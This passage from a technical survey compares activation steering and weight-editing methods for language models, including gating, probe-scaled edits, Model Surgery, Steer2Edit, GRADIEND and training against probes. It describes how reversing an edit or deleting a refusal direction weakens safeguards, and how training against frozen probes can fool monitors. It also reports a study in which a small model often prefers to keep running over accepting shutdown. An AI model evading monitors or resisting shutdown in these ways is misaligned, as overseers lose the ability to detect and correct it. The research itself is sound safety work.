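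Features can also matter jointly when none of them seems to matter alone. In Qwen, three features were linked to philosophy, disclaimers and wonder. Suppressing any one of them left recipes and instructions for changing a tyre intact, but suppressing all three filled parts of 7 out of 72 answers with meaningless codes. Random directions that distorted the activations by a similar amount did this in 6 of 2,400 answers. Five other sets of three features never did it in 360 answers, though they damaged the text in other ways. On Llama 3.1 8B, suppressing a single feature strongly enough to match the size of the joint edit did similar damage, so the size of the edit may explain the result there.

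Testing features one at a time could therefore miss harm from an edit like SHIFT's, which removes dozens at once. An edit can also remove too little. Cui, Shen and Yang (2026) found in *SAE Interventions are Unreliable* that a behaviour suppressed by an edit to autoencoder features can return while the edit is still in place.

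## What decides when an edit is applied and how strong it is?

An edit to well-chosen heads or features can still do harm on inputs that don't need it. A gate is meant to prevent this. In the simplest version, the edit runs only when a detector's score for the current activation passes a threshold. Lowering the threshold misses fewer of the inputs that need the edit (false negatives) but applies it to more harmless ones (false positives). The edit's strength α can also depend on the score, so that the edit changes some activations more than others.

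### Checking the prompt

*Programming Refusal with Conditional Activation Steering* (2024) introduced CAST, which adds a refusal vector only when the prompt resembles a chosen category, such as harmful requests. To check for a match, CAST compares the direction of the activation with that of a "condition vector" for the category. Users can combine several conditions, or reverse the comparison so that the model refuses everything outside one category.

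According to *C-ΔΘ* (2026), CAST checks its condition only while the model reads the prompt. This saves computation, but CAST can't react if a harmless prompt leads to a harmful reply. A search over the early layers finds the layer and threshold that best separate harmful from harmless training prompts.

A gate tuned this way can fail on prompts unlike its training examples. *AlphaSteer* (2025), which presents a competing method, reports that models with CAST scored 0% on two sets of mathematics problems. In Llama 3.1 8B, most of these problems fell on the harmful side of the threshold, so the model refused them. Adding mathematics to the harmless examples might well have fixed the gate, but users would first have to discover the failure.

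### Probes on the heads of one layer

*Distributional Surgery for Language Model Activations* (Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) introduces RADIANT, which uses probes to decide both whether to edit and which attention heads to edit. It trains a linear probe on every head and selects the layer whose probes work best together. If enough of that layer's probes flag a text as undesirable, RADIANT edits the heads whose own probes flagged it. It edits only one layer because changing an early layer alters the activations that later probes receive, which could make those probes less accurate.

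The probes are trained to minimise

false positive rate + c × false negative rate

so a larger c makes them miss less and raise more false alarms. With c = 2.5, RADIANT raised the share of truthful answers on TruthfulQA from 22.2% to 44.5% for the original LLaMA 7B, compared with 28.0% for ITI. The share of informative answers fell from 95.5% to 90.8%.

However, at this setting the probes wrongly flagged an average of 78% of desirable texts. With c = 1, they flagged only 32%, but just 26.0% of the model's answers were truthful. RADIANT therefore did best when it applied its edit most of the time, which makes it closer to editing one layer on every input than its design suggests. Some selectivity may still help, since truthfulness fell to 38.9% with c = 3, when the probes flagged 97% of desirable texts.

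The type of edit also mattered more than the choice of heads. The main score is again the truthful share multiplied by the informative share. ITI scored 26.5%, and applying its edit to RADIANT's heads raised this only to 26.9%. Applying RADIANT's edit to ITI's heads gave 36.7%, not far below the 40.4% of the full RADIANT method.

### Scaling the edit at every token

Ferrando de las Morenas, Suau and colleagues (2026), in *Dynamically Scaled Activation Steering* (DSAS), replace the on/off gate with a continuous one. At each layer, a probe estimates the probability g(h) that a token's activation comes from undesirable text. The edit becomes

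h ← (1 − g(h))·h + g(h)·T(h)

where T(h) is the activation after a full-strength edit of any kind. If T adds αv, the formula adds α·g(h)·v, so a token with g(h) = 0.05 gets a twentieth of the full push.

For toxicity, the researchers trained the probes on 32 toxic and 32 non-toxic sentences. They averaged the activations over each sentence because nobody had labelled which tokens made it toxic, then applied the trained probes to single tokens. With so few examples and so many entries in h, a probe could easily separate the two groups by chance, so the researchers reduced each activation to five numbers before fitting the probes.

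The gate also needs examples of text to leave alone, and these can differ from examples of the wanted behaviour. If an edit is meant to produce refusals, the wanted examples are refusals, but the gate has to stay closed on ordinary text. When Ferrando de las Morenas and colleagues trained the gate and the edit together without examples of text to leave alone, the gate opened almost fully for every token. Adding a penalty for changing ordinary text fixed this.

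The table shows toxicity in per cent on prompts designed to provoke it, and MMLU accuracy for the largest model. For each method, the researchers chose the strength that gave the lowest toxicity without raising perplexity on Wikipedia text by more than 5% or lowering MMLU by more than 3%. (Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts a text.) The LinEAS edit learns how to scale and shift each entry of h.

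| | Qwen2.5 1.5B: toxicity | Gemma 2 2B: toxicity | Qwen2.5 7B: toxicity | Qwen2.5 7B: MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No edit | 25.5 | 18.5 | 29.4 | 74.2 |
| CAST | 11.5 | 14.1 | 11.1 | 74.3 |
| CAA | 13.7 | 4.5 | 14.2 | 73.1 |
| CAA with DSAS | 8.6 | 3.5 | 9.8 | 73.0 |
| LinEAS | 9.8 | 6.5 | 15.6 | 73.6 |
| LinEAS with DSAS | 4.0 | 2.3 | 12.8 | 73.8 |

Adding DSAS lowered toxicity in every case, with about the same loss of capability. The gate seems to allow a stronger edit within the same limits because it mostly stays closed on the texts used to measure capability. But those texts are Wikipedia sentences and exam questions, which are rarely toxic, so we learn little from these tests about the quality of the model's text when the gate opens.

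In an example from the same work, the researchers steered a model away from bananas, using twice the strength with DSAS as without it. Given the opening of a fairy tale, the model drifted into programming with plain CAA but continued the story with DSAS. Given a sentence about a monkey that loves bananas, the model with DSAS and CAA avoided the fruit but wrote that the monkey "lives in the file". With DSAS and ITI, it wrote fairly sensibly about cheese. DSAS protected the unrelated text, but the quality of the banana text depended on whether the edit was CAA or ITI.

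### Gating single entries of the activation

When a gate like CAST's or DSAS's opens, the edit still changes every entry of h. Fereidouni and colleagues add two gates for each entry and call the pair GAPS.

The first gate is fixed in advance and keeps only entries that carry information about the unwanted concept. For each entry, the researchers estimate the probability that its value is higher in a random example with the concept than in one without it. A probability of 0.5 means the entry carries no information. They keep an entry only if its estimate is more than seven standard errors from 0.5. With 700 examples of each kind, one standard error is about 0.015, so they keep entries with estimates below 0.39 or above 0.61.

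The second gate checks at every token whether the entry currently shows the unwanted concept. It models the entry's values with two bell curves, one for examples with the concept and one for examples without it, and edits the entry only if its current value is more likely under the first curve. For example, if an entry averages 1 in toxic text and 0 in other text, with a standard deviation of 1 in both, the gate edits it only when its value is above 0.5, where the curves cross.

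This rule assumes that toxic and harmless text are equally common. If only one text in ten were toxic, Bayes' rule would raise the threshold in this example from 0.5 to 2.7. Fereidouni and colleagues suggest adjusting the assumption for real use but leave this for later work.

They tested GAPS on reducing toxicity and removing seven concepts, such as "church" and "balloon", with the same limits on perplexity and MMLU as in the DSAS table. MMLU here is the average probability of the right answer. The table shows the percentage of toxic continuations and how often the concepts still appeared, as a percentage of the unedited rate.

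| | Gemma 3 4B: toxic | Qwen3 1.7B: toxic | Gemma 3 4B: concepts left | Qwen3 1.7B: concepts left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No edit | 6.52 | 6.42 | 100 | 100 |
| CAST | 3.70 | 3.56 | 65 | 67 |
| CAST with GAPS | 2.14 | 2.12 | 49 | 61 |
| DSAS | 3.52 | 4.06 | 68 | 66 |
| DSAS with the second gate only | 1.26 | 1.86 | 56 | 60 |
| DSAS with GAPS | 0.48 | 2.32 | 53 | 59 |

GAPS improved on CAST and DSAS in all eight comparisons. Most of the gain came from the gate that checks an entry's current value. The fixed gate usually added a little more, although it made DSAS worse on Qwen's toxicity. In concept removal, about half or more of the mentions remained even with the best settings.

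The 0.48% result is impressive, but the unedited model was already non-toxic more than 93% of the time. The comparison is also slightly uneven because DSAS with GAPS had a higher perplexity on Gemma (16.5) than DSAS alone (15.8), though both were within the limit.

### The strength that reaches a chosen probability

A gate decides whether to edit, and a linear detector can also supply a strength. Let its score be s(h) = w·h + b, and let ‖w‖ be the length of w. A step of size α along the unit vector w/‖w‖ raises the score by exactly α‖w‖. In logistic regression, a probability p corresponds to a score of

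logit(p) = ln(p / (1 − p))

To reach p, the edit therefore needs s(h) + α‖w‖ = logit(p), which gives

α = (logit(p) − s(h)) / ‖w‖

For example, if the score is −1, ‖w‖ is 2 and the target is 0.9, then logit(0.9) is 2.197 and α = (2.197 + 1)/2, or about 1.6. If the score is already above logit(0.9), the formula gives a negative number and the edit does nothing, so the rule also works as a gate.

| Starting score | Starting probability | Step to reach 0.9 | Step to reach 0.9999 |
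|---|---|---|---|
| −5 | 0.7% | 3.6 | 7.1 |
| −1 | 27% | 1.6 | 5.1 |
| 2 | 88% | 0.1 | 3.6 |
| 3 | 95% | 0 | 3.1 |

*RAPTOR* (Gao, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) uses this rule, taken from *Controlling Large Language Models Through Concept Activation Vectors* (2025). In the earlier paper, the push away from toxicity was stronger for more toxic prompts.

The formula depends on the probe's scale as well as its direction. Doubling both w and b leaves every classification unchanged, but in the example the score becomes −2, ‖w‖ becomes 4, and the step needed to reach 0.9 shrinks from 1.6 to 1.05. The scale can be nearly arbitrary. If a probe separates its training examples perfectly, making w longer always improves the fit, so ordinary logistic regression has no best length for w. Gao, Zhu and colleagues found perfect separation in 152 of 168 combinations of layer and dataset.

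RAPTOR keeps the weights from growing without limit by adding a penalty on the squared length of w. It uses the penalty size that gives the most accurate probe on held-out examples. This gives w a definite length, but accuracy doesn't depend on whether the probabilities are realistic, so a probe output of 0.9 may not mean that nine in ten such texts have the concept.

**Reaching the target doesn't mean that the behaviour changed.** Gao, Zhu and colleagues aimed for a probability of 0.9999 (or 0.0001 to remove a concept) and reached it in every case they tested. The formula guarantees this, so it isn't evidence that the text changed. Neither this rule nor K-Steering's search for the largest coherent strength includes a check that the behaviour has appeared.

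The researchers therefore had a language model judge three samples of text written from each of 100 neutral prompts about films. Of the 300 samples, 160 were valid for every method. The average strength of the intended sentiment rose only from 1.74 to 2.88 on a scale from 1 to 10. In one printed example, steering towards hate speech produced the sentence "Understanding diverse perspectives fosters a richer and more inclusive society."

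RADIANT's edit also worked best at a strength far beyond what was needed to cross its probe's boundary, and the researchers could find that strength only by testing the model's answers. The edit moves the average score of the flagged activations a chosen number of standard deviations past the boundary. If the scores follow a bell curve, a shift of five standard deviations puts all but about one in 3.5 million on the desirable side. But only 28.4% of LLaMA 7B's answers were truthful at that strength, compared with 44.5% at 15 standard deviations. At 20, truthfulness fell slightly and the share of informative answers dropped to 84.2%.

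One reason for the gap may be that part of w points in directions that later layers hardly use. *Capacity, Responsiveness and Alignment* (2026) describes probes restricted to the 128 directions with the most influence on later computation. These probes were less accurate than ordinary ones (a median of 90.4%, compared with 93.8%) but steered better. The median improvement in the steering score ranged from 17% on Llama to 118% on Gemma.

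### A complete system for shutdown responses

A system can also test an edit's effect on the output before accepting the edit. *Guarded Gradient-Based Activation Steering of Shutdown Responses in Qwen3.5-0.8B*, a September 2026 study by Farhad Davaripour, combines such a test with a gate and a gradient. The small model reads an invented scenario and chooses between two answers labelled A and B. In shutdown scenarios, one answer (STOP) accepts the shutdown and the other (KEEP) leaves the process running. The system tries to change KEEP answers to STOP without affecting other tasks.

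1. **Gate.** A classifier estimates the probability that the scenario is about shutdown. It uses XGBoost, a method that adds up the outputs of many small decision trees. Its 50 inputs summarise the activations at layers 6, 10 and 18. If the probability is below 0.45, or the model already prefers STOP, the system does nothing.
2. **Direction.** The system uses one fixed vector at layer 10. Davaripour computed the gradient of the KEEP logit minus the STOP logit for 24 training scenarios, averaged the results and scaled the average to length 1. Each scenario appeared with the answers in both orders, so the average should cancel any part of the gradient that merely favours a letter.
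3. **Strength.** The system moves the activation against this direction by 1%, 2%, 5%, 10% and 20% of the activation's own length, starting with the smallest.
4. **Checks.** It accepts the first strength at which the preferred answer changes to STOP, the probability of KEEP relative to STOP falls, and the model still puts enough probability on the two valid answers. Their combined probability must be at least 0.5 and may not drop by more than 0.02. If no strength passes, the system keeps the original output.

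The check on KEEP's probability adds almost nothing, because the preferred answer can't change unless that probability falls. The check on the valid answers is more useful, since it rejects edits that work by pushing the model towards unrelated tokens.

Davaripour chose this policy from 160 candidates using the training scenarios, then tested it on 192 new scenarios, half of them about shutdown. The gate flagged 72 of the 96 shutdown scenarios (75% recall) and eight of the 96 controls, so 90% of the scenarios it flagged were about shutdown (its precision).

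That precision depends on the even split. If only one scenario in 100 were about shutdown, the same error rates would give about 75 correct detections and 825 false alarms in 10,000 scenarios, a precision of about 8%. In ordinary use, the later checks would have to stop most of the unnecessary edits.

No decision changed on the controls, including the eight that the gate flagged. This is encouraging, but eight is a small sample. The controls also have no STOP answer, so it is unclear how an edit could have passed the first check on them, and the result may be partly due to the test's design.

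The system changed the answer in only two of the 96 shutdown scenarios, both of which involved shutting down the model itself. In each, the answer changed for only one order of the answer options. The unedited model already chose STOP when the order was reversed, so the edit made the answers consistent. Counting each order separately, the share of STOP answers rose from 39.6% to 40.6%.

The edit was a bigger weakness than the gate. The model preferred KEEP in 84 presentations of scenarios that the gate correctly detected, and the edit changed that preference in two. Davaripour chose layer 10 based on earlier exploratory work and did not compare it with other layers for this task. The strength limit may also have been too low. Of the four successful edits, including two from an earlier validation test, three needed the maximum strength of 20% and one needed 10%.

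The two changes don't show that the gradient supplied a useful direction. The system gets up to five attempts and keeps only a success, so some changes could come from repeated trying. If each attempt had an independent 0.5% chance of changing the answer, five attempts would succeed about 2.5% of the time, or in about two of 84 presentations. The real attempts are not independent, since they all use the same direction, but the calculation shows that a random direction could match the result with a very low success rate per attempt.

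Davaripour acknowledges that the work lacks a baseline with the same number of attempts. Such a baseline could use many random directions with the same gate, strengths and checks. Giving a difference-of-means vector the same five attempts would also show whether the gradient is better than the usual way of choosing a direction. Either comparison would need many more scenarios, because a difference of one or two changed answers could easily be due to chance.

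## How are these edits made permanent in the weights?

An edit to activations needs code that interrupts the model while it runs. Such code can be hard to add to software that serves many users at once, because that software is built to run a fixed sequence of computations, as Sun, Yan and colleagues point out in *Steer2Edit* (2026). An edit to the weights needs no added code and doesn't slow the model down. But it is present for every input, and no outside gate can turn it off where it isn't needed, so any selectivity has to come from the edited weights themselves.

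### Which activation edits fit into the weights

Suppose one component of the model multiplies its input z by a weight matrix W. Changing W by ΔW changes the component's output by ΔW·z, which depends on z. A steering vector is the same for every z, so no ΔW can reproduce it exactly.

*Does Fine-Tuning Undo Activation Steering?* (2026) shows that deleting a direction can be made permanent by editing the weights. If d has length 1, deleting it from a component's output h leaves h − d(d·h). When h = Wz, this equals (W − ddᵀW)z, where ddᵀ is the matrix that keeps only the part of a vector along d, so the permanent edit replaces W with W − ddᵀW. Adding a multiple of ddᵀW to W amplifies whatever the component already writes along d. It can't introduce a concept that is absent, because any multiple of zero is zero. Some models also store constants that a layer adds to its output, and these could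 hold a steering vector, but Llama models have none.

*WAQS* (2026) describes a non-linear detector, the quadratic probe, whose edits can be built into fixed weights. Non-linear detectors generally seem a poor fit for this, because their gradients change with the activation. The detector z = h₁·h₂ from the earlier example is a quadratic probe. Its gradient is (h₂, h₁), so a step with α = 0.1 multiplies h by the matrix with rows (1, 0.1) and (0.1, 1). This matrix takes (1, 2) to (1.2, 2.1) and (−1, 2) to (−0.8, 1.9), as before. The same matrix raises the second entry for the first input and lowers it for the second, and it can be merged into the model's weights.

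For other edits, the match is approximate. *Weight Updates as Activation Shifts* (2026) shows that changing weights is equivalent to shifting activations to first order, but this equivalence may not hold when the changes are large.

### Model Surgery: writing a probe into neurons

Wang, Yue and colleagues (2024), in *Model Surgery*, use a probe both to choose weights and to change them. To make Llama 2 7B less toxic, they take three steps:

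1. Train a linear probe on the average activation over all the tokens of a comment. The probe classified 90% of held-out comments correctly. Call its direction for toxic text w.
2. Compare w with the gate vector of every MLP neuron. In Llama models, a neuron outputs almost nothing when the dot product of its gate vector and the incoming activation is far below zero. Of the 352,256 gate vectors, select the 16,384 that point most nearly opposite to w. These neurons should mostly stay silent on toxic text.
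3. Add αw to each selected gate vector.

Suppose a selected gate vector has a dot product of −2 with a toxic activation x, and w·x is 3. With α = 1, the edit raises the dot product to 1 and the neuron switches on. On a mathematics problem where w·x is close to 0, the dot product barely changes. The neuron's own threshold therefore determines whether the edit switches it on. Consistent with this, Wang and colleagues found that the edit made neurons much more active on toxic prompts and hardly affected their activity on mathematics questions.

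The method assumes that neurons inactive on toxic text will counteract toxicity once they are active, but it never checks what they write to the residual stream. The table gives results in per cent and includes two control edits that help test this assumption. General ability is the average score on four benchmarks.

| Llama 2 7B | Toxicity: RealToxicityPrompts | Toxicity: ToxiGen | General ability |
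|---|---|---|---|
| No edit | 51.4 | 79.1 | 35.9 |
| Model Surgery | 5.2 | 39.9 | 34.9 |
| Probe direction added to random gate vectors | 15.0 | 74.5 | 34.7 |
| Random direction added to the selected gate vectors | 41.2 | 76.9 | 35.1 |
| Toxic direction subtracted from the last layer's activations | 15.9 | 53.5 | 21.6 |
| Fine-tuning on preferred and rejected replies (DPO) | 8.5 | 68.7 | 35.6 |

On RealToxicityPrompts, adding the probe direction to random neurons achieved almost four fifths of the full reduction in toxicity. The choice of neurons mattered far more on ToxiGen, where editing random ones made little difference. The choice of weight matrix also mattered, since editing any of the six other matrices in a layer left toxicity on RealToxicityPrompts at 26% or higher.

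The edit also lowered toxicity on RealToxicityPrompts from 46.9% to 7.7% for Mistral 7B and from 43.5% to 11.8% for the 70-billion-parameter Llama 2. It takes half an hour on one GPU for the 7-billion-parameter model and needs no backward pass through the language model.

Low toxicity doesn't guarantee sensible text. One prompt describes a feminist berating a man called Benjamin and ends with "calling him a". The unedited model produced "sexist pig" and "misogynist", while the edited model at α = 1 produced "suffering male" and "suffering male artist". For α between −3 and 0.5, the continuation didn't change.

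Changing the sign of the edit reverses its effect. With a probe for jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around a model's safeguards), the edit raised the chat model's refusal rate on such prompts from 64.6% to 77.4%. The opposite sign lowered it to 49.5% with no loss of general ability, so the same procedure, which takes little compute, can also weaken a model's safeguards. Successive edits can also accumulate side effects. When Wang and colleagues made the detoxified model more negative in tone, its toxicity stayed low, but its general ability fell from 34.9% to 33.2%.

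### Steer2Edit: from a steering vector to many small weight changes

Sun and colleagues start from steering vectors instead of a probe. For each layer, they compute a difference of means v for the output of the attention block and another for the MLP block. For safety, they subtract the average for helpful replies to harmless questions from the average for refusals of harmful requests. They then give each attention head and each MLP neuron its own change,

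ΔW = λukᵀ

where W is the matrix that converts the component's input h into its contribution to the residual stream. The change adds λ(k·h)u to the component's output. Here u sets the direction of the added output, k determines which inputs trigger it, and λ is its strength. Such a change is called rank-one because its output always lies along a single direction.

**The output direction u** is v scaled to length 1. This follows from requiring that the edit leave everything perpendicular to v alone.

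The input direction k should make the edit strongest on inputs where the component already writes most along v. The amount it writes along v is v·Wh, which equals (Wᵀv)·h. Sun and colleagues look for the k whose dot product with h correlates best with this amount across inputs. Setting k to Wᵀv, scaled to length 1, makes the correlation perfect.

**The strength λ** depends on a score g, the cosine between v and the component's output for its average input. The formula is

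λ = sign(g) · max(|g| − ρa, 0) / (ρ(1 − a))

where ρ limits the total amount of editing and a controls how many components the method leaves alone. With ρ = 0.2 and a = 0.8, a component needs a score beyond ±0.16 to receive any change. A score of 0.20 gives λ = 1, a score of −0.18 gives λ = −0.5, and a score of 0.10 gives zero.

The full edit multiplies a component's output along v by 1 + λ/‖Wᵀu‖ and leaves the rest of the output unchanged. This is the amplification described above, with a separate setting for each component. Suppose one head writes +2 along v on average and another writes −2. Raising the first to +3 moves the stream towards v by 1, and so does weakening the second to −1.

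The formulas give the weight changes directly from averages collected during ordinary runs of the model, with no gradient step. So g, unlike an attribution score, contains no information about how later layers use what a component writes. The method needs a search over three settings (ρ for attention, ρ for MLPs, and a), starting with 125 combinations, whereas most competing steering methods had one strength to tune.

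Sun and colleagues compared it with three steering methods, including CAA and a version that steers every block of every layer. They report that, at matched performance on unrelated tasks, it beat the best of these by an average of 17.2% in safety, 9.8% in truthfulness and 12.2% in shortening the model's reasoning. CAA came close only for safety on Mistral 7B. The table shows some of the safety results, in per cent. "Attacks refused" is the average refusal rate under two jailbreak methods, and general ability is the average accuracy on three benchmarks.

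| Model | Method | Attacks refused | General ability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | No edit | 49.9 | 35.5 |
| | ITI, best compromise | 70.5 | 27.2 |
| | Steer2Edit | 88.2 | 28.0 |
| Llama 2 70B | No edit | 66.6 | 51.8 |
| | Steering every layer, medium strength | 78.9 | 48.1 |
| | Steering every layer, higher strength | 79.4 | 37.9 |
| | Steer2Edit | 97.0 | 35.7 |
| Qwen2.5-VL 7B | No edit | 73.9 | 76.6 |
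| | Steering every layer, medium strength | 85.4 | 76.0 |
| | Steer2Edit | 98.2 | 76.0 |

At matched performance, Steer2Edit made every model here refuse more attacks than the other methods did, but its edits can still cause a large loss of ability. On Llama 2 70B, general ability fell by 16 points, and accuracy on school math problems dropped from 48.3% to 26.9%. On the Qwen model, the same kind of edit caused almost no loss.

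More refusals could simply mean that the model refuses everything, so Sun and colleagues tested it on about 1,000 harmless prompts that sound risky. The edit raised refusals of these prompts from 60.1% to 66.4% on Llama 2 7B. When they instead steered every layer, at a strength that gave about the same rate (65.8%), the model refused only 60.5% of attacks. Steer2Edit was therefore much better at distinguishing attacks from harmless prompts.

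The choice of k contributed to this selectivity. When the researchers replaced it with the component's average input, the edited Llama 2 7B refused just as many attacks (87.9%) but scored 21.8% on general ability instead of 28.0%. Editing every component, by setting a to zero, broke the model, perhaps partly because the total edit was too strong. It refused almost no attacks and scored 6.3% on general ability.

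The method raised Llama 3 8B's TruthfulQA score from 40.3% to 53.1% but lowered its general ability score from 65.8% to 62.7%. A language model had labelled the answers used to compute v. With labels from a different model, the scores were 50.6% and 66.3%, so truthfulness improved by less, but general ability did not fall.

The edit for shorter reasoning cut Qwen3 4B's average answer on MATH-500 from 6,675 tokens to about 4,100. Some of the lost text seems to have been useful. On GPQA, a set of difficult science questions, the edited model scored 44.4%, while a variant of the edit that barely shortened MATH-500 answers scored 67.5%. The edits for safety and truthfulness were concentrated in a few attention heads, while those for reasoning length were spread over many MLP neurons.

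### GRADIEND: learning a weight change from weight gradients

*Model Surgery* and *Steer2Edit* measure activations and then work out which weights to change. *GRADIEND* (Drechsel and Herbold, 2025) instead measures gradients with respect to the weights, which ordinary training also uses.

In the sentence "Alice explained the vision as best [MASK] could", the model has to fill in the masked word. The factual answer is "she" and the alternative is "he". A backward pass for each answer gives a gradient with one entry per weight. Much of each gradient relates to the sentence in general and cancels when one is subtracted from the other. The difference shows how the weights would have to change to favour one pronoun over the other.

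GRADIEND learns to predict this difference from the factual gradient S alone, using a single number:

z = tanh(w·S + b)

D = z·v + c

The encoder w reads the gradient and produces z, which lies between −1 and 1. The decoder turns z into a weight change D, and training makes D as close as possible to the true difference. Since w, v and c each have one entry per model weight covered, GRADIEND has about three times as many parameters as the weights it covers. The researchers included every layer except the final part that turns activations into token probabilities, so that the edit would have to change the model's internal processing.

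A single number, z, is enough to distinguish women's names from men's. The vector v holds the part of the weight change that reverses between the two, such as favouring "she" over "he" in general. The vector c holds the part they share, which is the link between a name and the matching pronoun. Weakening this link is one way to reduce bias, and Drechsel and Herbold found that c alone, with z set to 0, gave a suitable direction.

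The edit is W ← W + αD. The researchers tried 15 values of z with 16 values of α and kept the combination that best balanced the two pronouns, among those where both pronouns remained likely and the model still predicted neutral text well.

They tested the method on seven models, from BERT and GPT-2 to two versions of Llama 3.2 3B. For race and religion, they trained a separate GRADIEND for each pair of groups, using Wikipedia sentences with words such as "Jewish" or "African" masked. On new examples, the correlation between z and the correct group averaged 0.98 for gender and 0.92 to 0.96 for the six race and religion pairs. The race and religion correlations were lower in the Llama models (0.71 to 0.90), probably because their tokenizer splits many of these words into several tokens. Unrelated words, which never appeared in training, mostly gave values near 0.

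The encoder also learned unintended distinctions. In BERT, the detector trained on "Black" and "White" behaved more like a detector for White versus non-White, and the religion detectors placed Judaism and Islam closer to each other than to Christianity.

Changing the bias was harder than detecting it. The table shows each method's rank on two bias tests, averaged over the models, where 1 is best and 0 is worst.

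| | Gender | Race | Religion |
|---|---|---|---|
| No edit | 0.17 | 0.44 | 0.33 |
| GRADIEND | 0.46 | 0.36 to 0.58 | 0.42 to 0.44 |
| Further training on text with the group words swapped | 0.44 | 0.44 | 0.58 |
| Deleting directions found by linear classifiers (INLP) | 0.67 | 0.46 | 0.54 |

For gender, GRADIEND slightly outperformed the other methods that change weights, and it lowered the language-modelling score by only 0.7 points out of 87.5. INLP did better but needs extra code at run time. Combining GRADIEND and INLP gave the best result, 0.88.

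The results for race were poor. The Asian–White edit ranked best of the three GRADIEND edits, but it improved one bias test, worsened the other, and lowered the language modelling score by 5.5 points. Drechsel and Herbold suggest that less careful training data may be a cause, since "Christian" could be a first name and "black" a colour. Each edit also covers only two of the three groups.

The researchers deliberately made some models favour women and others favour men. In the gender ranking, these ranked 0.36 and 0.32 respectively, well above the unedited models, so a better rank on these tests may not mean a fairer model.

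Later work tries to make the weight change more specific. *Understanding or Memorizing?* (2026) applies GRADIEND to German articles, for example to swap "der" and "die" in the nominative case only. For every other combination of gender and case, it adds training examples in which the factual and alternative answers are the same, so their gradients cancel exactly and the decoder learns to make no change in those cases. *The GRADIEND Python Package* (2026) makes the method available to other researchers. Drechsel and Herbold later found, over fifteen tasks, that plain averages of gradient differences generally gave stronger interventions than the learned encoder and decoder, so a simpler approach may work at least as well.

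### Fine-tuning on a probe's score

A probe can also guide ordinary training. The model writes a reply, the probe scores its activations, and the gradient of that score passes back through the probe and the model to the weights. K-Steering and similar methods use only the gradient through the probe, and use it to move an activation once. Fine-tuning updates the weights in small steps until the model produces different activations on its own.

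Wang and colleagues made a simple permanent edit to check that their toxicity probe pointed in a useful direction. They kept the probe fixed and trained all of Llama 2 7B's weights to move activations away from its toxic side. Toxicity fell from 51.4% to 19.3% on RealToxicityPrompts but only from 79.1% to 74.8% on ToxiGen.

Optimising a model against a detector can make the detector uninformative, because the model may learn to get the desired score from it without behaving any differently. In *Probe-based Fine-tuning for Reducing Toxicity*, Wehner and Fritz (2025) found that new probes trained after fine-tuning were again highly accurate. They also found that training against several probes at once brought little practical benefit.

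*Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability* (2026) tests whether such training can make an unsafe model safe. The researchers started with Mistral 7B, which its developers had not trained to refuse, and a Llama 3 8B model whose refusal direction they had deleted. If s(h) is the probe's score for a token, with positive values meaning "harmful", the training minimises

mean of max(0, 1 + s(h)) + β · (drift on ordinary prompts)

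The first term pushes each token's score down to −1 and then stops. The second penalises changes in the model's predictions on harmless requests.

The researchers varied the type of probe and how they maintained it during training. The simplest was a single linear probe. The most complex, called a polytope, combined 16 probes on non-linear features and flagged a token if any of them did. In some runs, the researchers kept the probes frozen. In others, they continued training the probes after every step, using the same labelled texts but the current model's activations. In a third set, they retrained the probes from scratch each time, which gave broadly similar results to continued training.

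The table shows how harmful the replies to 40 dangerous requests were, as scored by a language model from 0 to 1. In the "prefilled" columns, each reply already began with an agreement to help.

| | Mistral 7B | Mistral 7B, prefilled | Llama 3 8B | Llama 3 8B, prefilled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0.73 | 0.77 | 0.76 | 0.72 |
| Frozen linear probe | 0.61 | 0.60 | 0.53 | 0.41 |
| Updated linear probe | 0.06 | 0.03 | 0.22 | 0.14 |
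| Frozen polytope | 0.67 | 0.60 | 0.63 | 0.64 |
| Updated polytope | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.05 | 0.07 |
| DPO with 750 pairs of replies | 0.15 | 0.66 | 0.52 | 0.73 |

Updating the probes made a much larger difference than the type of probe. With frozen probes, the first term of the loss fell to zero while the models kept helping with harmful requests. The researchers traced this to all the activations shifting together. Suppose harmful texts score +2 on average and harmless ones −2. If training lowers every score by 4, the averages become −2 and −6, and the frozen probe classifies both groups as harmless on average. The gap between the averages is still 4, so an updated probe can move its boundary to −4 and flag harmful texts again. A uniform shift therefore lowers the loss only briefly when the probes are updated. The updated probes also rotated by up to about 90 degrees during training.

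Explicit refusals made up at most 1% of replies, so they don't explain the low scores. When asked for a tutorial on making a bomb, the trained Llama model said that a "bomb" is an exceptionally tasty dish and gave a recipe for chicken fajitas. Other replies looked like compliance but contained nothing usable, and many, especially from Mistral, were broken text. The loss specifies only which activations to avoid, so training doesn't favor a clear refusal over gibberish. On ordinary requests the models remained useful, keeping at least 95% of their average score on three general benchmarks and refusing no more than 6% of harmless prompts.

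The smaller differences are uncertain because there were only 40 prompts. The Llama model trained with an updated linear probe scored 0.22 in the main test and 0.35 in another evaluation with the same prompts.

Training against dishonesty gave more coherent replies. The researchers measured how often Qwen3 14B's answers under pressure were consistent with what it said it believed when asked plainly. Training raised this rate from 47% to 63% with a linear probe, 70% with the non-linear polytope and 75% with a linear polytope. These figures are probably a little high, since the researchers used the same test to choose the best point in each training run.

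**Detectability after training.** The researchers trained new linear probes on the finished models and measured how often the probes scored a random harmful text above a random harmless one. The table gives the results for models trained with updated probes, with honesty measured the same way.

| | Mistral 7B: harmfulness | Llama 3 8B: harmfulness | Qwen3 14B: dishonesty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0.88 | 0.89 | 0.99 |
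| After training with the linear probe | 0.87 | 0.90 | 0.98 |
| After training with the polytope | 0.85 | 0.87 | 0.99 |

Both properties stayed almost as easy to detect as before. Harmfulness remained detectable even after training with frozen probes, so a monitor that has stopped working may only need retraining. However, the labelled texts came from existing datasets or from the models before training, so the test shows that a trained model still represents the difference between harmful and harmless texts when it reads them. It gives less direct evidence that a probe would detect a harmful reply the trained model writes itself.

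A common attack finds a model's refusal direction and deletes it from the weights. This raised the harmfulness score of the standard Llama 3 8B from 0.09 to 0.76 but changed the scores of models trained with updated probes by at most 0.07, presumably because they hardly rely on refusing. Ordinary fine-tuning on 400 harmless conversations did far more damage, raising the score of the Llama model trained with the updated polytope from 0.09 to 0.83, while the standard Llama model stayed at about 0.12. The researchers suggest, without having tested it, that further training overrides the small weight update that had made the model safe.

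## Does the model's own output gradient make a better edit than a detector?

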